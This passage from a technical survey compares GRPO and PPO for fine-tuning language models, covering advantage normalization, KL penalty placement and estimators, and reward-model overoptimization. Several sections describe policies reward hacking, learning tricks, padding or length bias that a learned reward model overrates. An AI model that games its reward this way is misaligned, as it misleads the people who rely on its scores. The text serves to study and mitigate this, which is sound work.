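Like GRPO, PPO implementations usually normalize advantages, but they do so over the whole batch instead of within each prompt's group. In practice, the two methods therefore differ in how much weight they give each prompt.

Suppose a batch contains two groups, one with scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the other with 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03. After subtracting each group's mean, the standard deviation over all eight answers is about 0.79. Dividing by it gives advantages of ±1.90 and ±0.63 in the first group, but only ±0.019 and ±0.006 in the second. The first group has 100 times the weight of the second, whereas GRPO weights them equally. (PPO subtracts the critic's predictions instead of a group mean, so its advantages would differ from these, but it also uses one scale for the whole batch.)

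This protection depends on the other groups in the batch. If rewards are nearly tied in every group, the batch's standard deviation is also small, and dividing by it scales the errors back up to full size.

Batch normalization also handles a single extreme score worse than GRPO does. In a batch of 1,024 answers, one advantage can reach √1023, or about 32, and the same outlier shrinks the advantages on every other prompt. In GRPO, an outlier affects only its own group. Hu and colleagues recommend batch normalization partly because it is robust to outliers, but this holds only for moderate ones. GRPO's advantages cannot exceed √(G − 1), although Hu and colleagues warn that they explode as σ approaches zero. The multiplier 1/σ grows without limit, but the distances from the mean shrink along with σ. The danger in a near-tie group is that reward model errors determine the direction of an ordinary-sized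 update.

The optimizer complicates the comparison further. Most GRPO training uses AdamW, which divides a running average of the gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes both quantities ten times larger, so the factor cancels. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni et al., 2026) proves that uniform rescaling has no effect on AdamW's updates if there is no KL penalty and the small constant that AdamW adds to prevent division by zero is negligible. With a KL penalty, rescaling the reward would change its strength relative to the penalty. The constant is 10⁻⁸ by default in PyTorch, but some reinforcement learning software uses 10⁻⁵, which can matter when gradients are small.

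AdamW cannot undo a difference in weight between two prompts in the same batch, because it only receives their combined gradient. In the example above, it could rescale the whole update, but the 100-to-1 ratio would remain. Ge and colleagues trained with AdamW and still found that dividing by each prompt's own σ gave different results from dividing by the batch's standard deviation.

AdamW also weakens the slowdown that Razin and colleagues describe, since their proof assumes plain gradient steps. If the score differences shrink gradually on all prompts, the running average of squared gradients shrinks too, and AdamW restores much of the step size. A developer who switches from GRPO to Dr. GRPO should therefore not expect training to slow down by itself as answers converge. The switch helps mainly by giving more weight to prompts whose answers still differ clearly in score.

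### Is a correct ranking enough?

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*. They argue that GRPO works with an imperfect reward model as long as the model ranks the answers correctly, and that normalization reduces the effect of errors by cancelling any bias that all the answers share.

They trained Qwen models of up to 14 billion parameters on prompts designed to elicit unsafe answers, sampling four answers per prompt and using no KL penalty. A learned model scored politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety, and all four scores improved. In a small blind comparison of the 7-billion-parameter models, three annotators preferred the trained model's answer on 72% of 100 prompts and the original's on 10%.

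A reward model can rank a group's answers correctly and still produce wrong advantages, unless the group has only two answers. If the true scores are 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the reward model gives 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 3, the order is right, but the third answer's advantage falls from 0.45 to −0.50. Training then discourages an answer it should encourage. The best answer still has the highest advantage, so such errors are more likely to slow the policy's improvement than to lead the policy toward bad answers.

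The greater problem is that training changes which answers the reward model has to rank. Suppose 1 answer in 100 uses a trick, and these answers are worse than all the others but score higher. The reward model then misranks only about 2% of random pairs, so it would look excellent on an accuracy test. But about 8% of groups of 8 contain at least one such answer, and the trick gets a positive advantage whenever it appears alongside answers that don't use it, so training makes the trick more common. Once half of the policy's answers use it, the reward model misranks half of all pairs, even though its weights haven't changed.

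Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, observed this decline in summarization experiments with a gold model. They trained with Dr. GRPO, and as the policy moved away from its starting point, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own answers fell toward 50%. The share of answers whose advantage had the wrong sign grew during training. The gold score peaked at a KL divergence of about 100 and then collapsed while the proxy reward kept rising. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by σ, so a policy can evidently find misranked answers without that division.

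Li, Li and colleagues don't test this stage of training in their experiments. They had no held-out gold model, relied mostly on the reward model used in training, and made the human comparison at only one point in the run. A run still on the rising part of the overoptimization curve would give the same results. They acknowledge that a policy could exploit systematic errors. They also suggest that a large update in a group with a very small σ might be harmless on average, because the answers are about equally good. That holds if the errors are random, but if the reward model consistently scores longer answers higher, the updates from every such group would push the policy toward longer answers.

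Ono and colleagues also measured which advantages are the least reliable. They divided the size of each answer's advantage by the distance between the reward model's internal representation of that answer and the average representation for its group. This ratio is low when an answer's representation is far from the average but its score is close to the others. Advantages with lower ratios matched the gold model's sign less often. Dr. GRPO gives little weight to an answer whose score is close to the group's mean. In a near-tie group, all the scores are close to the mean, and dividing by σ would scale these unreliable advantages up to the same size as those in any other group.

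## Where does the KL penalty sit in PPO and in GRPO, and what does each version restrain?

PPO for language models subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO includes it in the objective as a separate term. GRPO divides the reward model's scores by their standard deviation within each group, but this scaling doesn't apply to the penalty. Even with the same reference model and the same β, the two versions can still update the policy in different directions.

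### Two placements

PPO charges the policy at every token. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the general form, in which the reward for each token includes a KL charge. With a reward model that scores only finished answers, this becomes

reward at token t = (score, if t is the last token) − β · log(π / π_ref)

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to that token. PPO's critic predicts the sum of these rewards, so a token's advantage reflects the charges on all the tokens that follow it. Suppose an answer opens with an ordinary phrase and continues with three paragraphs of filler that the reference model would almost never write. The opening costs little by itself, but PPO also discourages the opening because it leads to the filler.

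GRPO computes the advantage from the scores alone. It puts the KL penalty in the loss and differentiates it directly, penalizing each token only for its own divergence from the reference model. The tokens in an ordinary opening are therefore not penalized for filler that comes later. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this kind of penalty omits part of the gradient, because an early token changes which later tokens the policy is likely to write.

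GRPO's penalty also lacks the ratio ρ, which corrects the reward part of the objective when the policy has changed since it generated the batch. *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that omitting it biases the gradient. There is no such bias if each batch is used for a single update, as in *DeepSeekMath*.

### Three ways to estimate the divergence

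Calculating the exact KL divergence would mean summing over every possible answer, so training software estimates it from the tokens that the policy samples. Three common estimators go back to Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*. With u = π_ref / π, they are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½ (log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

Suppose only two tokens, A and B, are possible at some point in an answer. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, while the reference model gives them 0.4 and 0.6.

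| Estimator | Value if the policy samples A | Value if it samples B | Average over the policy's samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.69 | −1.10 | 0.33 |
| k2 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| k3 | 0.19 | 0.90 | 0.33 |

The true divergence is 0.33, so k1 and k3 are unbiased and k2 is slightly biased. A single k1 value can be negative, although the divergence cannot. k3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample, which makes it attractive for monitoring a run. GRPO uses k3 in the loss, the quantity that training minimizes.

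### An unbiased value can have the wrong gradient

Training uses the gradient of the penalty, and an estimator that gives the right value on average can still give the wrong gradient. The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each sample and how often each sample occurs. If the estimator is in the loss, automatic differentiation captures only the change in its value on each sample, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. Training treats an estimator in the reward as a fixed number, so the gradient captures only the change in how often each sample occurs.

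In the two-token example, let z be the policy network's raw score for A minus its raw score for B, so that A's probability is 1 / (1 + e^−z). A small increase in z raises A's log-probability by 0.2 times the increase and lowers B's by 0.8 times the increase. The slope of the true divergence with respect to z is positive, at 0.29, so minimizing the divergence lowers z and makes A less likely, as it should.

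With k1 in the loss, the reference model's probability is a constant and drops out during differentiation. The average slope is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. The terms also cancel for any number of tokens, so k1 in the loss adds noise but doesn't pull the policy toward the reference model.

When k2 is in the loss, each sample's contribution to the gradient is multiplied by its log-ratio. The average slope is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.69 + 0.2 × (−0.8) × (−1.10) = 0.29, which is correct even though k2 is the only biased estimator of the KL value. With k3, the multiplier is 1 − u, which is 0.5 for A and −2 for B, so the average slope is 0.40 instead of 0.29.

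| Estimator and placement | Average slope (correct value: 0.29) |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | 0.29 |
| k1 in the loss | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | 0.29 |
| k3 in the loss (GRPO) | 0.40 |
| k3 in the reward | −0.11 |
| k3 in both | 0.29 |

Tang and Munos (2025) prove the three results for the loss in general in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, and they call the restraining effect of k3 incidental. The effect comes from the term u − 1, which averages zero and is included only to reduce variance. Doubling this term would double the pull toward the reference model but leave the estimate of the divergence unbiased, and removing it would leave k1, which has no pull.

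*Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025; not the group that proposed Dr. GRPO) proves that k1 in the reward and k2 in the loss have the same expected gradient when the samples come from the current policy. The proof treats a whole answer as a single choice. Software usually applies k2 to each token separately, which leaves out the effect of early tokens on later ones, so the two versions are not interchangeable in practice.

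### What the two directions restrain

The slope of 0.40 comes from a different divergence than the one PPO penalizes. PPO penalizes the reverse KL, which averages the log-ratio over the policy's samples. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains that this penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference model would not. The forward KL averages over the reference model's samples and penalizes the policy for no longer producing what the reference model would. At each token, k3 in the loss gives the gradient of the forward KL. But the policy still generates the text before that token, and Tang and Munos show that the combined gradient isn't the gradient of any standard divergence between whole answers.

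The difference matters when a policy learns a new output that the reward model overrates. If the policy now picks a certain token half the time and the reference model would pick it once in a million times, the reverse KL is 6.2 nats and the forward KL is 0.69. If the reference model would pick it once in a billion times, the reverse KL rises to 9.7 nats, but the forward KL stays at 0.69 because it reflects only the halving of the usual tokens' probabilities.

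The multipliers show the same thing for a single sample. In the one-in-a-million case, the log-ratio is 13.1, while GRPO's 1 − u is just under 1. Because 1 − u can't exceed 1, GRPO's pull against an overused token never exceeds β, no matter how far the policy has drifted. Liu and colleagues expect this weakness to show up late in training, when the policy often gives its own tokens much more probability than the reference model does. Dai and colleagues found that reward models are least accurate on answers containing tokens that would not occur in the preference data. If the reference model rarely produces those tokens either, k3 restrains them only weakly.

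k3 has the opposite problem when the policy's probability for a token has fallen close to zero. If the policy gives the token a probability of 0.001 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the log-ratio is −6.2 but 1 − u is −499. The policy will rarely sample that token, but when it does, the correction is very large. Hu and colleagues think this instability explains why runs with k3 need frequent resets of the reference model.

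Tang and Munos also give formulas for the policies that would result if training fully optimized the score r minus β times each divergence:

Reverse KL: π proportional to π_ref · e^(r/β)

Forward KL: π = β · π_ref / (λ − r)

The constant λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that an exploit raises the score by 1 point, all other answers score the same, and β is 0.1. If the reference model produces the exploit once in a million answers, the optimal policy uses it in 2% of answers under reverse KL and 90% under forward KL. If the reference model produces it once in a thousand answers, the optimal policy uses it in 96% of answers under reverse KL and still about 90% under forward KL. Reverse KL can therefore restrain an exploit that is very rare in the reference model's answers, but not a more common one, while forward KL has nearly the same effect on both.

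A GRPO run will not settle exactly at these values, because it normalizes the scores and applies the penalty token by token. It may also never sample a one-in-a-million exploit. But the formulas are a reason not to assume that findings about PPO's penalty carry over to GRPO. One such finding, from Gao and colleagues, is that the penalty affected the gold score the same way early stopping did.

### Experiments with automatic checks

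Tang and Munos tested the estimators on small problems where they could calculate the optimal policy. With k3 in the loss, training converged to the forward KL optimum instead of the intended one. When they minimized the divergence without a reward, k3 brought the policy closer to the reference model, but more slowly than the correct gradient. With k1 in the loss, the policy drifted away.

Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO, using 8 answers per prompt, β = 0.5, and rewards from programs that checked the answer and its format. The run with k1 in the loss was almost indistinguishable from a run without a penalty. Both k2 and k3 restrained the policy, and k2 kept its probabilities somewhat closer to the reference model's than k3 did.

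Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *A Comedy of Estimators*, testing k1 and k3 in both the reward and the loss. They used RLOO, with five answers per prompt, to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of the MATH benchmark, with β set to 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.

- With k1 in the loss, Llama became unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1.
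- With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β.
- With k3 in the loss, as in GRPO, training was stable.
- With k1 in the reward, as in PPO, training was also stable, and the final models did best.

The two-token example suggests why k3 fails in the reward. Its slope is −0.11, which has the wrong sign. The policy already produces B less often than the reference model does, and k3 penalizes B more than A, so training makes B even rarer. k1 is negative for B, so it acts as a bonus and makes B more likely again. Shah and colleagues also tried k3 in both the reward and the loss, which makes the gradient correct, and this worked better than k3 in the loss alone.

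At β = 0.05, k1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, beat k3 in the loss for both models. The average relative gain for Qwen was 6% on mathematics tests and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology questions. For Llama, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on the science questions. Shah and colleagues found that neither the forward KL nor the randomness of the policies' outputs explained the gains. Some of the difference may come from how strongly each version held the policy back, since the same β doesn't guarantee the same amount of restraint.

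A second set of runs used Dr. GRPO with β = 0.005 and answers from versions of the policy several updates old. Qwen3-4B-Instruct trained on Countdown, a number puzzle, and Qwen2.5-7B trained on MATH again. Some runs without a penalty became unstable. Adding either k1 to the reward or k3 to the loss prevented this, and k1 in the reward again gave the better results on MATH and the science questions.

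Every reward in these experiments came from an automatic check, not a learned reward model, so the policy had no preference model to exploit, and the penalty mostly hindered training on fresh samples. Lower values of β gave better results on MATH, and the best run in a further test on predicting what programs do had no penalty. With a learned reward, the penalty also has to keep the policy away from answers that the reward model misjudges, and a version that better preserves mathematical ability is not necessarily better at that.

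### When the penalty goes through group normalization

RLOO and Dr. GRPO don't divide by the group spread, so Shah and colleagues' results don't show what happens if a developer moves the penalty into the reward in standard GRPO. With that change, standard GRPO would subtract β times an answer's total log-ratio from its score, then normalize the result within the group.

Suppose four answers have scores of 3.00, 3.01, 3.02 and 3.03, summed log-ratios of 10, 12, 8 and 14 nats, and β is 0.01. After the penalty, their rewards are 2.90, 2.89, 2.94 and 2.89, which give advantages of −0.24, −0.73, 1.70 and −0.73. The fourth answer has the highest score, but its advantage falls from 1.34 to −0.73 because it is furthest from the reference model. If the scores were 0, 1, 2 and 3 with the same log-ratios, the penalty would lower its advantage only from 1.34 to 1.33.

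Yao and colleagues argue that putting the KL penalty inside the reward distorts GRPO's objective. With right-or-wrong rewards, dividing by σ makes GRPO maximize 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. This weights each prompt's reward gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 when the policy succeeds half the time and about 10 when it succeeds 1% of the time. A penalty inside the reward is weighted similarly, so its strength varies by prompt. The penalty also changes σ itself, and GRPO spreads it equally over every token in an answer, whereas PPO can penalize each token differently.

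Liu and colleagues recommend the opposite order, combining the reward and the penalty before normalizing, because this preserves the trade-off that β sets. The two papers differ on what β should hold constant. The penalty belongs inside the normalization if one nat of divergence should always subtract the same number of reward points, and outside if it should always subtract the same amount of normalized advantage. With a learned reward, near-tie groups are some reason to put the penalty inside, where it could outweigh score differences that are too small to trust.

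Yao and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 30 billion parameters, on about 12,000 mathematics problems with five answers per prompt. All three models collapsed when the KL penalty was in the reward before group normalization, but not when it was in the loss.

Groups in which every answer is wrong, which normally have no effect on training, may have contributed to the collapse. With the penalty in the reward, the rewards in such a group differ only because of the log-ratios, and dividing by σ cancels β. Log-ratios of 10, 12, 8 and 14 nats would then give advantages of 0.45, −0.45, 1.34 and −1.34 at any β above zero, so lowering β would not shrink them. The same happens when every answer is right. A reward model rarely gives exactly equal scores, so the size of β would still matter in most groups, but it would matter little when the scores are nearly equal.

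Yao and colleagues' own method normalizes the scores first and then subtracts, at each token, β times the sum of the log-ratios from that token onward. Each token's penalty therefore includes later tokens again, but the penalty does not affect σ. With this method, the 30-billion-parameter model solved 64% of the AIME 2024 competition problems at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 51% with the penalty in the loss. The 4-billion-parameter model solved fewer with the new method, 41% compared with 47%, so the advantage is not yet reliable.

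*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, advises developers to put k1 in the reward because nearly every GRPO implementation uses the biased k3 loss. That advice is reasonable for RLOO, Dr. GRPO or batch normalization of advantages, but in GRPO with division by σ it could reproduce the setup that collapsed. A smaller change is to keep the penalty in the loss and switch to k2. The training library verl has an option that reports the value of k3 but uses the gradient of k2.

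### Preference rewards

No published experiment appears to have changed only where GRPO applies the KL penalty while training on a learned preference reward. The closest comparison is by Hu and colleagues, who trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to about 700,000 preference pairs. They compared GRPO, which sampled four answers per prompt, with REINFORCE++, which sampled one, put the k1 estimate of KL in the reward and normalized advantages over the batch.

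GRPO's proxy reward rose quickly, but so did its KL divergence. REINFORCE++ gained reward more steadily, with a much smaller divergence. Hu and colleagues interpret GRPO's curve as a sign of reward hacking, but the final models scored almost the same on the chat benchmark Arena-Hard (46.8 for GRPO and 46.7 for REINFORCE++). GRPO's answers were about 3% longer. The gap in divergence fits the idea that the k3 estimator in the loss restrains drift less than the k1 estimator in the reward, but the normalization and the number of answers per prompt also differed, and either could have caused the gap. Without a gold score, the larger divergence doesn't show that GRPO's answers got worse.

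## How strong is a given KL coefficient once rewards are normalized?

GRPO divides the reward term by the group spread σ but leaves the KL penalty unscaled, so the same β can restrain the policy firmly on one prompt and hardly at all on another. This may be one reason GRPO drifted further than REINFORCE++ in Hu and colleagues' comparison.

### The penalty in score units

For a single prompt, GRPO roughly maximizes

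expected score / σ − β · KL

Multiplying this by a positive number doesn't change which policy maximizes it. If σ is treated as fixed, multiplying by σ gives

expected score − βσ · KL

PPO's objective for language models has the same form, with β in place of βσ. Vojnovic and Yun therefore describe βσ as GRPO's effective regularization constant. With β = 0.04, the penalty per nat of divergence is 0.08 score points in a group with a spread of 2, but only 0.004 points in a group with a spread of 0.1.

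Suppose length bias makes the reward for one answer 0.05 points higher than for an equally good one. Under the reverse KL that PPO penalizes, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the other by e raised to the power of 0.05 divided by the KL coefficient. That factor is 1.9 for a coefficient of 0.08 and about 270,000 for 0.004. In PPO with β = 0.04, it is 3.5 on every prompt. PPO implementations rescale advantages over the batch, but the reward already includes the KL penalty, so rescaling doesn't change the penalty's weight relative to the reward model's score.

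The KL penalty also weakens relative to the reward as a GRPO run converges. If a prompt has two possible answers that score 1 point apart, σ is 0.5 while the policy picks each half the time, and βσ is 0.02. Once the policy picks the better one 99% of the time, σ calculated over many samples is about 0.1 and βσ is 0.004. The exception is when every answer in a group gets the same score, which is common when a prompt has so few possible answers. With the policy at 99%, 92% of groups of eight would contain only the better answer, so all their advantages would be zero and only the penalty would act.

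For right-or-wrong rewards, *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) derives how far the optimal policy moves from its starting point when the KL coefficient β is large. With raw rewards, the KL divergence is about p(1 − p)/(2β²), where p is the initial success rate, so it is about 25 times larger on a prompt with a 50% success rate than on one with a 1% rate. With normalized rewards, it is about 1/(2β²) on every prompt.

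A developer can't undo this by scaling each prompt's rewards, because the division cancels the scaling. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) suggests either removing the division or giving each prompt its own KL coefficient.

### Where training would settle

The calculation above treats σ as fixed, but σ changes as the policy does. Vojnovic and Yun deal with this by looking for stationary policies, which GRPO would leave unchanged if it sampled its groups from them. They ignore clipping and treat a whole answer as a single choice. Let Ā be the average advantage that an answer would get in groups sampled from the policy. Every answer that a stationary policy still produces then satisfies

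π = π_ref / (1 − Ā/β)

Standard training from human feedback instead multiplies π_ref by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). GRPO's formula has the shape that Tang and Munos found for the forward KL. (Vojnovic and Yun use the opposite names and call that divergence the reverse KL.)

With β = 0.04, an average advantage of 0.02 doubles an answer's probability relative to the reference model, and 0.036 multiplies it by 10. No surviving answer can have an average advantage of 0.04 or more, because the denominator has to stay positive. The best answers must therefore become so common that GRPO mostly compares them with each other. An average advantage of −1 divides an answer's probability by only 26, whereas exponential weighting would divide it by about 70 billion.

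Vojnovic and Yun solve the case of two possible answers, a and b, exactly. In groups of two, let γ be the probability that a outscores b minus the probability that b outscores a. If γ is positive, the final probability of a is

π(a) = ½ · [ 1 − β/γ + √( (1 − β/γ)² + 4(β/γ) · π_ref(a) ) ]

The policy ends up choosing *a* with probability at least 1 − β/γ. If the reward model always gives *a* the higher score, γ is 1, so with β = 0.04 the policy ends up choosing *a* at least 96% of the time. This holds however small the score difference is and however rarely the reference model chose *a*, as long as it sometimes did.

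The same formula works for two kinds of answer, such as padded and unpadded. If padded answers make up 1% of the reference model's output and outscore unpadded ones in 55% of pairs containing one of each, γ is 0.1 and the padded share rises to 61%. With the reverse KL as the penalty, it would rise to only 11%.

In very large groups, the higher-scoring answer's final probability is at least 1/(1 + β²), or 99.8% for β = 0.04. This is higher than in groups of two because σ shrinks as the policy concentrates on one answer, and dividing by a smaller σ magnifies reward differences.

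A real run may stop long before it reaches a stationary policy, but such calculations can be accurate. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculated stationary policies for a reward with a bonus for diverse answers. In groups of four, the predicted value was 0.875 without dividing by σ and 0.686 with the division. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the division ended at 0.695.

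### Which effect comes from the division?

Vojnovic and Yun also consider replacing GRPO's penalty with the reverse KL and removing the division by σ. Applying their equations to an example shows the effect of each change separately. Suppose the reference model chooses a, the higher-scoring of two possible answers, 1% of the time, β is 0.04 and the groups are very large.

| Treatment of scores | Penalty | Final share of a if it leads by 0.02 | Final share of a if it leads by 2 |
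|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by σ | GRPO's | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Divided by σ | Reverse KL | 100% | 100% |
| Mean subtracted only | GRPO's | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Mean subtracted only | Reverse KL | 1.6% | 100% |

Dividing rewards by their group's standard deviation makes a lead of 0.02 as powerful as a lead of 2. GRPO's form of the KL penalty has a smaller effect here, preserving a small share of the lower-scoring answer. Switching to an unbiased KL estimator would therefore not stop a tiny, consistent scoring error from making one answer dominate when two answers score almost the same.

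The feedback between σ and the policy can also produce more than one stationary policy. Vojnovic and Yun find this for the reverse KL with division by σ when β is large. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) finds that GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards can have several stationary success rates too, and that 100% is almost always one of them.

### Reported coefficients

DeepSeek's published KL coefficients differ by a factor of 80, from 0.001 in *DeepSeek-R1* to 0.08 in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025). The second paper trained a language model to judge other models' answers. It tried coefficients of 0, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.08 and found 0.08 the most stable. When the coefficient was too small, the model tended to collapse on some parts of the benchmarks, such as chat, even though its training reward came from rules.

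Other GRPO runs mostly use lower values. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) used 0.02 to train a theorem prover. *Euston* (2026) used 0.001 to train a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical statements, and *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) used the same value on mathematics and code. *DeepTool* (2026) used 0 on reasoning with tools.

Default KL coefficients matter because many developers never change them. verl's *Config Explanation* gives a default of 0.001, although users have to switch the penalty on. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation for the TRL library, gives a default of 0, whereas Vojnovic and Yun reported a TRL default of 0.04 in 2025.

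*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* used human ratings to compare PPO models trained with different KL coefficients. Ratings were best at about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at both 0 and 2.

| Run or library | Algorithm | β | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | GRPO | 0.04 | Learned model of correctness |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, first stage | GRPO | 0.001 | Rules |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, end of second stage | GRPO | Apparently still 0.001 | Rules and learned preference models |
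| *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* | GRPO | 0.08 | Rules |
| *Rewarding the Unlikely* | GRPO | 0.02 | Proof checker |
| *Euston* | GRPO | 0.001 | Rules |
| *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* | GRPO | 0.001 | Answer checks and code tests |
| *DeepTool* | GRPO | 0 | Process supervision of tool use |
| Li, Li and colleagues | GRPO | 0 | Learned scores for safety and helpfulness |
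| verl default | GRPO | 0.001 | Chosen by the user |
| Hugging Face default | GRPO | 0 | Chosen by the user |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | PPO | 0.01–0.02 (best) | Learned preference model |

PPO and GRPO coefficients are on different scales. PPO's β is in score points per nat, while GRPO's is in group standard deviations (σ) per nat. A GRPO coefficient of 0.04 matches a PPO coefficient of 0.02 if σ is 0.5, or 0.004 if σ is 0.1. Doubling every score would halve the relative strength of PPO's penalty but leave GRPO's unchanged.

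The conversion also matters to a developer who stops dividing by σ. *Plan-R1* (2025), which trained a model to plan trajectories, notes that σ can't exceed 0.5 when rewards lie between 0 and 1, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. A β tuned with the division is too strong without it. If σ is typically 0.2, the same β becomes five times stronger in score units. *Plan-R1* avoids retuning β by rescaling the advantages with a fixed constant.

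Even after conversion, equal KL coefficients don't necessarily restrain the policy equally. *AutoRule* (2025) notes that the OpenRLHF library uses one KL estimator for PPO and another for GRPO, and Shah and colleagues found that both the choice of estimator and its placement affect training at the same β. The reference model can also change during training. *DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference with the latest policy every 400 steps during the first stage, so the penalty limited drift within each 400-step period but not over the whole stage. Some PPO runs also adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target.

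With a KL coefficient of 0.001, the length of the run probably limits drift more than the penalty does. The large-group formula would let the higher-scoring of two answers reach a probability of 99.9999%, and DeepSeek stopped training on preference rewards after 400 steps instead of relying on the penalty. Runs would be easier to compare if reports included the KL divergence each one reached, but TRL logs it only when β is above zero. TRL also logs the standard deviation of rewards over the full batch, not the within-group σ needed to calculate βσ.

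### Runs without a penalty

Hugging Face says that leaving out the KL term has become common practice. It cites Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO and the paper that introduced Dr. GRPO, all of which trained on reasoning problems with automatic checks. Its *Paper Index* also lists β = 0 for GSPO, a GRPO variant that computes the ratio ρ over whole answers. *DeepTool* and the safety training by Li, Li and colleagues bring the total to six examples, of which only the safety training clearly depended on a learned reward model.

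The success of the other runs is therefore weak evidence that developers can drop the penalty when training on preferences. In *GARDO*'s experiments with image generators, GRPO with β = 0 reached a high proxy reward but did poorly on diversity and on image quality measures that weren't part of training. PPO at β = 0 also received poor human ratings. A short run without a penalty could still work, since Gao and colleagues found that their penalty improved the gold score no more than early stopping did. But a developer who trains on a learned reward with TRL's default needs some other way to decide when to stop.

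### Heavy-tailed reward errors

A larger β doesn't always solve the problem either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty can fail if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model, yet be no better than that model in true quality.

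The proof constructs a policy that produces extreme scores slightly more often than the reference model does. Suppose the reference model's answers score above t with probability 1/t³, which is a heavy tail, and the new policy's answers do so with probability 10/t. Those answers then contribute at least 10 points to the policy's average score, however large t is.

| Score threshold t | New probability of exceeding it | KL if the reference probability is 1/t³ | KL if the reference probability is e^−t |
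|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10 nats |

With the heavy tail, the same gain requires less and less divergence as the exploit becomes rarer and more extreme. With the light tail in the last column, the required divergence stays near 10 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, the optimal policy's quality grows without bound as β approaches zero.

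They then tested two open reward models. Scores for 16,000 answers written by a Llama model looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, although results for random strings of tokens were less clear. A search for adversarial inputs found one with an unusually high score, but the Llama model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it in 1% of answers would have raised the KL divergence by about 13 nats and the average score by less than 0.03 points.

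*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) found less reassuring results when it attacked a reward model by optimizing token sequences with a KL penalty. The scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and a gold score rose and then fell. With Rényi divergence in place of KL, the gold score leveled off instead. Rényi divergence puts more weight than KL does on outputs that have become far more common than in the reference model. In the heavy-tailed example above, the order-2 Rényi divergence would be 11.5 nats at the first threshold and 18.4 at the second, so the penalty would rise rather than fall as exploits became rarer.

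GRPO's cap on advantages blocks the specific strategy in Kwa and colleagues' proof. An answer that appears once in 100,000 samples and scores a million adds 10 points to the average raw score. In groups of 64, where no advantage can exceed 7.94, it adds less than 0.0001 to the average normalized advantage. GRPO therefore barely rewards a policy for making an exploit more extreme while using it less often. An outlier also raises σ, which increases the effective KL coefficient. If seven answers score between 0 and 3 and an eighth scores 100, σ is about 33, and a β of 0.04 becomes an effective coefficient of 1.3.

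An exploit can still become more common, and under the stationary formulas it can make up 96% or more of the policy's output. This could be worse than the outcome in the theorem, where nearly all answers stay as good as the reference model's. But the policy has to sample the exploit first. A run of 1,700 steps with 512 answers per step samples about 870,000 answers, so an exploit that the reference model produces once in a billion answers would probably never appear, unless training on other answers made it more likely.

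Overoptimization doesn't require heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues suggest that Gao and colleagues' gold scores fell because the proxy's errors depended on true quality, and the answers it overrated most tended to be bad. Dividing rewards by the group spread can't correct such errors because it doesn't change which answer in a group scores highest.

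## Do GRPO runs exploit a reward model faster than PPO and other methods?

The published runs don't show that GRPO exploits a reward model faster than PPO. In the broadest comparison, PPO failed earlier and more completely. But part of that failure probably came from PPO's critic, and the runs also differed in learning rate, length and KL penalty. Comparisons between GRPO and other critic-free methods are similarly confounded, except for a few that changed only the division by the group spread σ.

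### PPO, A2C and GRPO on four base models

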